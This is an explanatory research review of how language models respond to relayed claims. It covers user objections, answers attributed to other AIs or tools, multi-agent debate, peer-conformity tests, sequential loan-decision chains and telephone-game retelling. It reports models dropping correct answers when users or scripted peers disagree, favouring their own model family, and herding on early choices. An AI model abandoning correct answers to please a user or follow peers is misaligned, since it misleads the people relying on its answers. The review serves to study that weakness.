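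Telling Sonnet 4.5 it was wrong did far more harm than good. The study didn't test objections attributed to another AI. Judging by Wang and Koch's dilemmas, these might have slightly less effect, since the user would no longer be the one objecting. But mentioning another AI might also suggest that someone had checked the answer, which would increase the effect.

### Real product names

Users who name the source of a claim will usually write "ChatGPT" or "Grok" rather than "another AI", and training may have biased a model for or against those products. A few studies have used real names, but they measured how models grade writing, not how many factual answers changed.

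Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on each of ten topics. The three models then picked the best post on each topic when the posts carried no names, the true names or false names. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% with the true names and 18% when they carried Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, but only 11% with the true names.

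Thirty blog posts are a small sample, and the false labels changed all three names at once. When Claude's posts were labelled "Gemini", ChatGPT's posts were labelled "Claude", so part of the drop could be due to the appeal of the "Claude" label on the competing posts. Ratings of individual qualities, such as coherence, changed by at most 12 points out of 100.

The direction of the bias isn't stable either. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a Claude model rated identical texts 0.28 higher on average when the label named a rival's model, while a Gemini model rated them 0.18 lower. The Claude result is roughly the opposite of what Saraf and colleagues found. It also varied a lot between texts, reaching 0.77 for one about chess, and the study had only four texts at that stage. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels changed how models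 rated research proposals, while who had actually written them made no significant difference, so the models were responding to the name and not to a familiar style.

The stated source of an answer can change a model's rating of it without changing the model's own answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (November 2026), Satla and Nagaraj gave models a proposed answer and attributed it either to the model itself or to another, unnamed assistant. Averaged over 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was attributed to the model. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions in that comparison corrected every one under both labels.

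That result is reassuring about small differences in ratings, but less so about relay. There were no failures under either label, so the test could not show that one label made failures more common, and harder questions might have given a different result. Satla and Nagaraj also explicitly asked for a decision about whether to correct the answer. Kawada and Kellis's puzzles suggest that models do much better when asked to judge a claim than when the claim is merely present.

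### Can the user's wording change the weight of a claim?

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137. She could pass this on in several ways that would seem natural to her.

| What she types | How the claim appears | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it's 137" | Her opinion | Less persuasive than a claimed calculator reading in all nine of Kawada and Kellis's models |
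| "Another AI says 137" | A rival AI's answer | About as persuasive as a friend in Bajaj and Tiganj's models; usually weaker than the user in Wang and Koch's dilemmas |
| "It calculated 137" | An instrument's reading | A reported tool result was nearly as persuasive as a real one for most of Shapira and colleagues' models |
| "A verified source says 137" | An authority's answer | Overturned 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models |

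There is good evidence that models treat a claim differently when it is presented as an instrument's output rather than as an opinion. The difference appeared in arithmetic and exam questions, and in both small downloadable models and most of the frontier models tested. A user can cause it without lying, since she may believe that the chatbot ran a calculation.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, the second system adopted the first system's answer on 48 of the 160 questions where the first was wrong and the second would have been right. If "it calculated" raised adoption by 17.6 points, the median difference between Kawada and Kellis's two wordings, that number would rise to 76. The stronger wording would also make the second system accept more correct claims, but it was already accepting 90% of those, so it could gain at most 16 right answers while making 28 extra errors.

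The position of a rival AI is much less certain. The two studies that tested it used yes-or-no questions with older or smaller models, and moral dilemmas. Neither compared an AI with a calculator. The labels also overlap in practice. "ChatGPT looked it up" describes both a rival AI and a search, and a model could treat it as either. If the search matters more, naming the AI would reduce the claim's weight only slightly.

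Almost all of these experiments also gave the model an answer without any reasoning. A label probably matters most when the model has nothing else to judge. If the user pastes the full working for 137, the second system can find the faulty step however she labels the source, although a long, fluent explanation could also make the mistake more convincing.

An experiment on real relays could ask a model the same factual questions while crediting correct and wrong claims to Grok, ChatGPT, a calculator or the user, then compare each answer with the one the model gives without seeing a claim. The studies that used real product names didn't ask factual questions, and Shapira and colleagues, who did, never credited a claim to another AI.

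## Experiments on models that see other models' answers

The experiments above mostly showed a model one claim and varied its label. In research on multi-agent systems, where several AI models work on a task together, a model sees the answers of several others, sometimes with their reasoning. No user relays these answers, but each model still has to choose between keeping its own answer and taking another model's, as the second system in a relay does.

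### Debate between copies of one model

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that many later studies follow:

1. Several copies of a model answer a question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. Each copy receives the others' responses, with a request to treat them as "additional advice" and give an updated answer.
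3. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

One copy alone solved 67.0% of arithmetic problems. A vote among copies that hadn't seen each other's answers got 69.0% right, and debate got 81.8%. On school maths word problems, the three figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The comparison with voting matters most, because voting alone can correct some individual mistakes. Debate scored 12.8 points higher than the vote on arithmetic and 4 points higher on the word problems.

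### When discussion lowers accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran the same procedure with mixed groups in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. They then compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of discussion.

Accuracy fell after discussion in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on common-sense questions. Standard errors were about two points, so many of these changes were no bigger than the noise, but some were large. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%, while that of a group with one copy of each model rose from 58% to 63%.

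Models changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and were most likely to do so when no other model in the group agreed with them. A second system that receives a wrong claim usually has nobody else in the conversation supporting its answer either. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models followed false claims about as often when only a private grader would see the answer.

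### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two parts of the procedure in *Debate or Vote*. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, using several forms of debate that differed in how many other copies' answers each copy could see.

| Average accuracy over seven question sets | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
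| Best form of debate, followed by a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

All of the gain came from voting, and discussion then reversed some of it. Longer discussions produced less accurate answers. When every Qwen copy saw all the others' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

The results differ most from those of 2023 in arithmetic. The Qwen copies got 99% of the problems right by voting but only 67% after five rounds of this kind of debate, worse than one copy alone. In the 2023 experiment, voting had reached only 69%, so there was much more room for discussion to improve the score. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few tests, such as medical questions when the copies had different roles, including doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%). With a larger Qwen model, the two methods were nearly equal.

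Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which discussion can't raise a copy's expected accuracy. Imagine a copy's opinion as an urn of balls, with a colour for each possible answer. The copy draws a ball to decide what to reply. Let *w* be the number of balls and *p* the share that stand for the right answer. The copy sees *n* replies and adds a ball for each. If those replies are right with the same probability *p*, it adds *np* right balls on average, and its new expected share is

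(*wp* + *np*) / (*w* + *n*) = *p*

Some copies move towards the truth and others away from it, but the average doesn't change. Mathematicians call this kind of sequence a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies did stay roughly flat from round to round.

The urn model assumes that a copy gives right and wrong replies the same weight, so it never judges them. The same reasoning applies to a relay. If the second system adopts correct and wrong claims at the same rate *r*, and the two systems' accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, its accuracy changes by

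*r*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

This holds no matter how correlated their errors are. Relaying claims between two equally accurate systems therefore doesn't make the second one more accurate, unless it can distinguish right claims from wrong ones.

To estimate how much accuracy the Qwen copies lost by dropping right answers, Choi and colleagues also ran a version in which a copy that gave the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, accuracy was 83% instead of 71%. The gain overstates what better judgment could achieve, because this method needs the answer key and gives each copy several chances to find the right answer. But it shows that the copies often had the right answer at some point.

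### Six peers who all agree

In a real debate, the other models' answers vary from question to question, so it's hard to tell why a model changed its answer. Conformity tests solve this by scripting the other participants, or peers, to all give the same answer.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built one of these tests, BenchForm, from 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of them on reasoning. They first asked each of 11 models the questions alone, then asked again after six peers had all given the right answer or all given a wrong one. When the peers were wrong, Llama 3.1 405B lost 10% of its correct answers, GPT-4o 24%, Gemma 2 27B 40%, and Qwen2 7B 95%. Nearly all the models date from 2024.

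When the peers had given right answers in several previous rounds and then gave a wrong one, GPT-4o lost 38% of its correct answers, up from 24% without those rounds, and Llama 3 70B lost 44%, up from 15%. Nobody told the models which earlier answers were right.

The opposite history lowered some models' accuracy even more. When peers who had been wrong in previous rounds gave the right answer, Llama 3 70B missed 70% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Someone who relays several claims in one long conversation also builds up a history like this, so a few false claims could make a chatbot reject a later true one.

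Breaking up the group had mixed effects. In the test with previously wrong peers, reducing the united group from six to three cut Llama 3 70B's losses from 70% to 33%. But when the peers had earned trust and then gave wrong answers, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's losses from about 30% to 40%. A single dissenter had the opposite effect on people in Asch's line experiments.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

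*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, June 2026) directly compared harmful and helpful changes of answer. The experiment used 2,500 questions and four small downloadable models from 2024. Each model gave its own answer, saw short replies from six invented peers, such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again.

In a comparison condition, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models lost 15.6% of their correct answers with these split peers and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. They fixed 32.7% of their wrong answers with split peers and 51.5% when all six gave the right answer. Agreement on a wrong answer therefore increased the share of correct answers lost by 47 percentage points, while agreement on the right answer increased the share of wrong answers fixed by only 19.

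The choice of comparison exaggerates that difference. The split group already favours the right answer, which has three backers, while no wrong answer has more than one. Making the group unanimously right adds three backers, but making it unanimously wrong removes the three who were right and gives one error all six. The two unanimous conditions are easier to compare with each other. In those, models lost 63% of their correct answers and fixed 51% of their wrong ones, a gap of 11 points.

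Some of that gap may not come from peer influence. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25% of their answers. Changing a correct answer always makes it wrong, but changing a wrong answer often produces another wrong one, so a model that changes answers at random will look easier to mislead than to correct. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that an answer letter alone doesn't help it work out the answer.

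BenchForm measured both directions too, which makes it possible to put the two experiments side by side.

| Model | Test | Correct answers lost, six wrong peers | Wrong answers fixed, six right peers | Lost ÷ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | BenchForm | 95% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2 72B | BenchForm | 29% | 56% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | BenchForm | 61% | 71% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | BenchForm | 15% | 36% | 0.41 |
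| Llama 3.1 8B | BenchForm | 35% | 32% | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BenchForm | 9% | 12% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | BenchForm | 10% | 29% | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qu and colleagues | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | Qu and colleagues | 61% | 40% | 1.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qu and colleagues | 18% | 5% | 3.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qu and colleagues | 80% | 59% | 1.35 |

Three of Qu and colleagues' four models were easier to mislead than to correct, but six of these seven BenchForm models were easier to correct than to mislead. Being easier to mislead therefore isn't a general property of language models, and it may be more common in small ones.

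The last column shows the smallest ratio of the first system's odds of being right to the second's at which a relay does no harm, using the break-even rule given earlier. If the second system is Llama 3.1 405B and is right 80% of the time, the first would need to be right about 58% of the time. If the second system is Gemma 2 9B with the same accuracy, the first would need to be right 94% of the time, because Gemma ignored nearly all corrections but still adopted some errors. These figures apply to a claim with six backers, and a single claim from a user might give different ratios.

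The peers also made different errors converge. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, 57% of the answers that had already been wrong changed to that one. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, this rate was 100%. At 57%, the relay would produce 81 false confirmations instead of 88.

Authority labels had much less effect than agreement among peers. When the peers were split, labelling one of them as an authority, such as a team leader, raised the share of correct answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the share of wrong answers fixed from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, a label shifted these rates by only two or three points in either direction.

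Another of Qu and colleagues' tests seems to show a stronger effect, but it can't separate the effect of the peers' labels from the effect of their number. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer about 30 points more often, whether it was right or wrong. The unlabelled peers always backed the opposite answer, so five labelled peers were also a majority of five to one.

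### Its own family or a rival's

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) tested whether it matters who the peers are. The researchers used 12 downloadable Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. On questions that a model had answered correctly alone, seven scripted participants all gave the same wrong letter. The researchers told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each participant as a member of that group or a different one.

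| Who gave the seven wrong answers | Adopted when answering at once | Adopted when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without a label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Models from its own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Members of its own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

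These models followed their own family more than twice as often as they followed GPT models, a statistically significant difference. They followed GPT models significantly less often than they followed unlabelled participants. Ten of the 12 models followed their own family more often than they followed unlabelled participants, but the overall increase wasn't significant.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes most of these effects, because the rates for either label with reasoning are close to the rate with no label. The direct difference between own-family and GPT peers was smaller with reasoning, but it was still 3.3 points and statistically significant.

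GPT was the only rival the researchers tested, so the result could reflect something about that name. But the gap was 12 points for the arbitrarily assigned "Blue" and "Green" groups, larger than for model families, which suggests a broader explanation. The models seem to have responded to whether a peer was on their side rather than to any information about its reliability. The col
our labels give no evidence about who is more likely to be right, so following them can't be a sensible use of evidence.

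Soffer and colleagues' finding that models preferred AI assistants over humans doesn't contradict Bajaj and Tiganj's results. In Bajaj and Tiganj's study, models gave humans more weight than LLMs only when the humans were described as experts, and Soffer and colleagues described theirs only as "participants". Claimed expertise seems to have mattered more than being human.

Without labels, replacing one wrong peer with a correct one made little difference. The average adoption rate went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which could easily be chance. The four largest models became slightly more resistant, while several small ones became less resistant. When the wrong majority came from the model's own family and the lone correct peer was a GPT model, adoption rose to 21.6%, compared with 16.4% when all the peers were wrong. This effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Telling a chatbot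 that a rival model disagrees with two models from its own family might therefore make it more likely to adopt those two models' answer, at least if it is an older model that answers without reasoning first.

All the planted answers were wrong, so the experiment measured whether models resist wrong answers but not whether they accept correct ones. A model that ignores GPT's errors because they come from GPT will probably ignore GPT's corrections too.

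### The same model in three tests

How well a model resists wrong peers depends heavily on the test. With six wrong peers, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35% of its correct answers in BenchForm and 80% in Qu and colleagues' test. Qwen2.5 7B lost 96% of its correct answers in Qu and colleagues' test. In Soffer and colleagues' test, with seven wrong peers, each model adopted the peers' answer at most 17% of the time.

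Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked the model to reconsider, which resembles a challenge. Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation with the peers' answers already in the prompt, as a user does when she pastes a claim into a second chatbot. They also counted only switches to the peers' answer, while Qu and colleagues counted any switch to a wrong one. The two studies also used different questions, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

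This makes it hard to tell whether newer models resist better. In Soffer and colleagues' test, larger models resisted better than smaller ones. The average adoption rate was 28% for the two smallest models, 10% for the six medium-sized ones and 7% for the four largest. The larger models also solved more of the questions alone, and models gave in most on the tasks they found hardest. But *Silent Dissent* (October 2026) reports that rates of giving in to peers didn't follow model size: 8% for Qwen3.5 4B, 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6 27B and 90% for a Llama model. Those rates also come from different sets of questions.

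The best evidence on current models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), also published in October. The researchers tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in sentences such as "the surgeon remained ______ throughout the long operation". The researchers asked 100 times to find out which words the model chose most often. They then had it choose between two words, first alone and then after telling it that other participants had picked the one it chose less often.

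All six models moved towards the participants' word. When the choice was between two words that the model often wrote itself, ten participants raised the share of answers using the less favoured word by an average of 49 percentage points. The increase ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model had never written the participants' word, the share rose by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and did not rise if the meaning was very different.

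Several words can fit a blank, so a model that switches hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The experiment shows that current models still respond to peers, but it doesn't measure how often they give up a correct fact. It also suggests that false claims are most dangerous in a relay when they seem plausible to the chatbot that receives them. The chatbot may easily reject an answer that looks absurd to it but accept one it was already considering, as Kawada and Kellis's models did in arithmetic.

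### One peer instead of ten

A user usually relays one or two claims, so the effect of a single peer is more relevant than that of a crowd. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied the number of participants. When the model chose between two words that it often wrote, one participant shifted its answers by 22 points, nearly half the effect of ten. Going from five participants to ten made almost no difference.

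*Agents Catching Agents* (August 2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. When two peers backed a wrong answer to a hard case and gave a reason based on the patient's details, the models adopted that answer 85% of the time on one question set and 82% on another. With one such peer, the rates were 73% and 72%. One peer that gave a reason was about as persuasive as two that gave none.

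In the same experiment, models adopted a wrong answer in 42 of 100 cases when it was stated confidently and in 14 when it was hedged. If relays work the same way, a user who drops a hedge could make the second system much more likely to accept the error.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (September 2026) tests the situation closest to a user pasting in another AI's full answer. The receiving model got one message containing another model's reasoning and conclusion. The researchers had taken a correct message and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. They used questions that the receiving model had already answered correctly from the evidence alone.

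GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer on 12 of 48 questions, a DeepSeek model on 13 of 51, and a Kimi model on 3 of 49. The first two models therefore resisted the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and the Kimi model 94% of the time. The Kimi model's few errors could be due to chance. Almost all the reasoning in the message still pointed to the right answer, so a careful reader could have noticed that it contradicted the conclusion. The DeepSeek model often cited the correct evidence in its explanation but still followed the wrong conclusion.

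### Claims that come with reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (June 2026) measured how much giving reasons makes a wrong claim more convincing by showing GPT-4o the same wrong answer in four forms. The 500 cases were chosen because the model seemed easy to sway on them, so the differences in rates between the forms are more informative than the rates themselves.

| How the wrong answer appeared | Adopted by GPT-4o |
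|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% |
| With a statement that it was correct | 64.8% |
| With generic text that didn't help solve the question | 78.2% |
| With a plausible wrong argument about the question | 87.0% |

Insisting that the answer was correct had no real effect. A plausible argument added 23 points, but text with no useful argument added 14, so more than half of the effect of giving reasons came from text that only looked like an explanation. A long answer pasted from another chatbot might gain some credibility in the same way, even if its reasoning is poor.

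Seeing other models' reasoning also helped models correct themselves, but it did not make them more accurate overall. In a debate among five models, the same researchers found 487 cases in which a model kept its answer when it saw only the others' answers, but adopted one of theirs when it also saw their reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

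*Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026) tested the answer and the reasoning in a peer's message separately. The answer alone moved models towards the peer by 0.59 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The reasoning, with the final line stating the answer removed, moved them by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. The second figure probably includes some of the answer's own influence, because the remaining reasoning may often have revealed the answer.

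### From a panel of peers to one user

Debate also protects against errors because the final vote can still select the correct answer even if one copy abandons it. A user who asks one chatbot and then another has no such vote and may take the second system's answer.

The speaker also differs, because most of these tests presented peers as other participants or agents, while a relayed claim comes from the user. Most of the models Wang and Koch tested gave more weight to the user's position than to another AI's. If that also holds for facts, a user who presents a chatbot's claim as her own belief could be more persuasive than a single peer in these experiments.

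The tests with a single message nevertheless give a rough idea of the size of the problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the second system would have been right on 160 that the first got wrong. It would adopt the first system's error on 40 of those with a resistance of 75%, and on about 10 with the Kimi model's 94%.

The results could be worse in a real relay, because the reasoning in those messages contradicted their conclusions. When a chatbot makes a mistake, its explanation usually supports the mistake, and that kind of argument was the most persuasive in the GPT-4o test.

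## Experiments on chains in which each AI builds on the last

In most of the experiments so far, researchers show a model a claim, record its answer, and stop there. In a chain, that answer becomes part of the next model's input. An error can then grow because more systems adopt it, or because each system states it more firmly than the last, so that "does not appear to be the mayor" becomes "isn't the mayor". Researchers have studied the first effect with long sequences of choices and the second with texts that models retell to one another.

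### How long a wrong answer should survive

The earlier example of 1,000 questions gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose a user carries only the latest answer to each new system, and every system is right 80% of the time on its own, with a resistance of 0.7 and a receptivity of 0.9. After a wrong answer, the next system is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After a right answer, it is right with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If *x* is the chance that the current answer is right, the chance for the next one is

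0.98*x* + 0.56(1 − *x*)

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, then to 94%, and levels off at about 97%. A wrong answer persists through three more systems only 9% of the time, so the later systems in this chain correct most errors.

That result assumes the systems err independently. If they all made exactly the same errors when asked blind, accuracy would stay at 80% however long the chain, because no system could correct another's error. The result also assumes that resistance stays the same when several systems have already agreed. If a growing majority lowered resistance to 0.3, a wrong answer would survive three more systems 44% of the time.

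### A Music Lab for AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the Music Lab with 13 models in October 2026 to see how a growing majority affects AI systems. They used an AI music generator to create 48 new songs, which could not have been in any model's training data, and showed the models only the titles and lyrics. Each agent was a fresh call to the model, with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Every recommendation added one to that song's count.

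The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each model. In one world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight others, 720 agents per world saw the running counts next to the titles, which appeared in random order. In the last eight, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended songs came first. The counts in every world started at zero.

Two measures capture what the counts did. Let *p*ᵥ(*i*) be song *i*'s share of all recommendations in world *v*, and *p*₀(*i*) its share in the world without counts. Divergence measures how far a world moved from the choices agents make when they can't see anyone else's:

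Divergence of world *v* = Σᵢ *p*ᵥ(*i*) × ln[*p*ᵥ(*i*) / *p*₀(*i*)]

It is zero when the shares are identical. Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds differed from one another. It is the average, over all 48 songs and all 28 pairs of worlds *v* and *w*, of

|*p*ᵥ(*i*) − *p*𝓌(*i*)|

In an invented case with two songs, song A gets 60% of recommendations without counts and song B gets 40%. If A gets 90% in every world with counts, divergence is 0.23 and unpredictability is zero, because the counts only exaggerated an existing preference. If A instead gets 90% in one world and 10% in another, the second world has a divergence of 0.55 and the two worlds differ by 0.8 on each song, which shows that early luck decided the winner.

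Both measures rose in all 13 models when agents could see counts. In the worlds with ranked lists, unpredictability averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 between groups that saw no counts. Because these are averages over 48 songs, they mean that about 57% of one world's recommendations would have to move to different songs to match another world's, compared with 7% without counts. The same model, with the same songs and instructions, produced very different hits depending on what a few early agents chose.

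The next table shows how closely final popularity in the ranked worlds correlated with the choices of agents who saw no counts, and with the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The capability score is a composite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Population | Capability score | Match with choices made without counts | Match between the first 30 agents and all later ones |
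|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People in the original Music Lab | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |

In the Gemma population, later agents copied the first 30 almost perfectly, and the songs themselves hardly affected their choices. For the stronger models, the high figures in the last column are weaker evidence of copying. Agents running the same model tend to choose the same songs, so the first 30 and the later agents would partly agree even if none of them saw any counts.

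### Stronger models herded less

In the ranked worlds, divergence fell as the capability score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people had in the original experiment, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. The eight models that answered without first reasoning diverged about three times as much as the five that reasoned. However, the reasoning models also had much higher capability scores on average, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

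If the trend continues, today's best chatbots should herd less than any of these 13 models. They should still herd somewhat, since Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models moved towards other participants' choice of word.

Having each agent read 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding, with average divergence in the ranked worlds falling from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent can only recommend a song it has opened, so part of the herding came from popular songs getting more attention, not from agents judging them more favorably. A relayed claim may similarly put one answer in front of the second system before it has considered any others. Making the models' output less random did not reduce the herding.

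However, populations of more capable models did not necessarily correct themselves. In the human Music Lab, later choices moved back towards people's independent taste in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the AI populations, some worlds moved back and others moved further away, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the AI populations might still have corrected themselves over a longer sequence. Populations whose popular songs already matched their independent taste also had less room to improve, which may partly explain the result for the strongest models, but not for Gemma.

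The design limits how far this result applies to relayed errors. Each population consisted of a single model, so a new agent brought little judgment that the earlier ones lacked. Chatbots from different companies might bring more, but their errors are correlated, so the gain would probably be modest. The task was also a matter of taste, so recommending a song too often wasn't a factual error, and no agent could look up the right answer.

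The comparison with people is the least certain part, because the researchers had no matched human group. The original participants heard real music, chose how many songs to play and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also clicked on songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of the human herding in the ranked worlds probably came from this habit of starting at the top, so the AI populations may have been more sensitive to popularity itself than the comparison suggests.

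*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of experiments on simulated AI societies, re-examined a herding test in which a model read a sentence reporting how many other agents had chosen each answer. Strong models recognised the test as a copy of a classic psychology experiment, which may have changed how they behaved. When the agents instead discussed the question at a round table, the herding shrank, and in some setups it disappeared. These findings are a good reason to distrust the size of the effect in such tests. But a user who writes "Grok and Gemini both say it's B" also gives the second system a report of votes without any discussion, so the version with more herding is closer to a relay.

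### Loan decisions made in sequence

Recommendation counts show only what earlier agents chose, while a pasted answer usually includes reasons too. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) tested chains that pass on reasons. Four agents, playing a risk manager, a data scientist, a regulator and a consumer advocate, took turns deciding whether to approve a loan. Each read the application and the decision, confidence and reasons of every agent before it, and the last agent's decision was final.

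The researchers invented 5,760 applications by using every combination of values for features such as credit score, income and age. They ran Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B with the roles in all 24 possible orders, and Qwen 2.5 72B in eight of them. All three models date from 2024.

The order of speakers changed the outcome a lot. The small Llama model approved between 36% and 95% of the same applications depending on the order, while the two large models approved between about 72% and 93%. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

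Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to cascades, which they say get stronger as models get larger. Agents running on the small model agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those running on the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none.

Agreement alone doesn't prove a cascade. All four agents ran on the same model and read the same application, so they might have agreed without seeing each other's decisions. The paper doesn't report how often agents agreed without that information. In a human urn experiment, each person has a different piece of evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) kept that feature in a version for AI models. An AI clinician learns one symptom, which points to the right diagnosis two times in three, and then sees other clinicians' opinions. Researchers can then calculate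 when the model should follow the others.

The loan paper's other numbers partly fill the gap. The first agent in a chain sees only the application, so it decides blind. If later agents almost never depart from its decision, the final approval rate is the first agent's blind approval rate. For Llama 70B, that rate would run from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the role, so two of the roles would disagree on at least 21.7% of applications when deciding alone. In the chain, they disagree on fewer than 0.1%, which would make this a very strong cascade.

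However, the paper says, without giving figures, that the roles' separate approval rates were "much closer together" than their rates in the chains. For the large models, this is hard to reconcile with agreement of 99.9%. The order effects are solid evidence that early agents influence later ones, but the size of the cascade is uncertain until someone publishes the blind decisions.

The claim that larger models cascade more also contradicts the Music Lab results. Hashemi and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because they compared 13 models and measured each against its own choices without popularity counts. But both findings could be true if a more capable model is less influenced by those counts and also writes more convincing reasons, which would make its mistakes harder for the next agent to reject. Neither experiment varied these two effects separately.

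In the loan chains, wording could change a decision even when the facts stayed the same. When an earlier agent used a hedge such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers later in the chain still received the hedge but tended to read it as a warning. Denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data.

### What gets lost when a text is retold

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied wording directly with an AI version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They gave the story to one copy of Gemini 3 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The next copy received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 such chains and tracked 26 details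 of the story.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. It had shrunk to about 50 words by the end. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader restored none of the lost details.

The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost usually did too. Percentages, quotations and people's arguments disappeared fastest, with half of them gone within one to three steps. Half the hedges were gone after one step.

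That last result rests on only two hedges. A councilman warned that the budget was "likely to increase", and the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims reach the end of a chain as plain facts. But the arguments in the story disappeared as quickly as the hedges. If the model dropped the councilman's warning altogether, the hedge disappeared without any claim becoming more certain. To show that retelling makes claims more certain, the researchers would have to count the claims that survived without their hedges.

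The instruction also called for the important parts, so some of this loss came from following it. The task is closer to a user summarising an answer before passing it on than to one pasting it whole.

Another text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, using phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained. The model had increasingly replaced statements about who believes what with an analytical framework, so a reader could no longer tell that the views were competing opinions. If users relayed claims from one AI system to another, this kind of loss would make a disputed claim look like background knowledge.

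Caveats may be especially likely to be lost when they appear alongside a stronger point. In texts containing four political arguments, 25% of the key ideas in the two more persuasive arguments survived, compared with 14% in the other two. When each text contained only one argument, the more persuasive ones had little or no advantage.

### Certainty moves towards the middle

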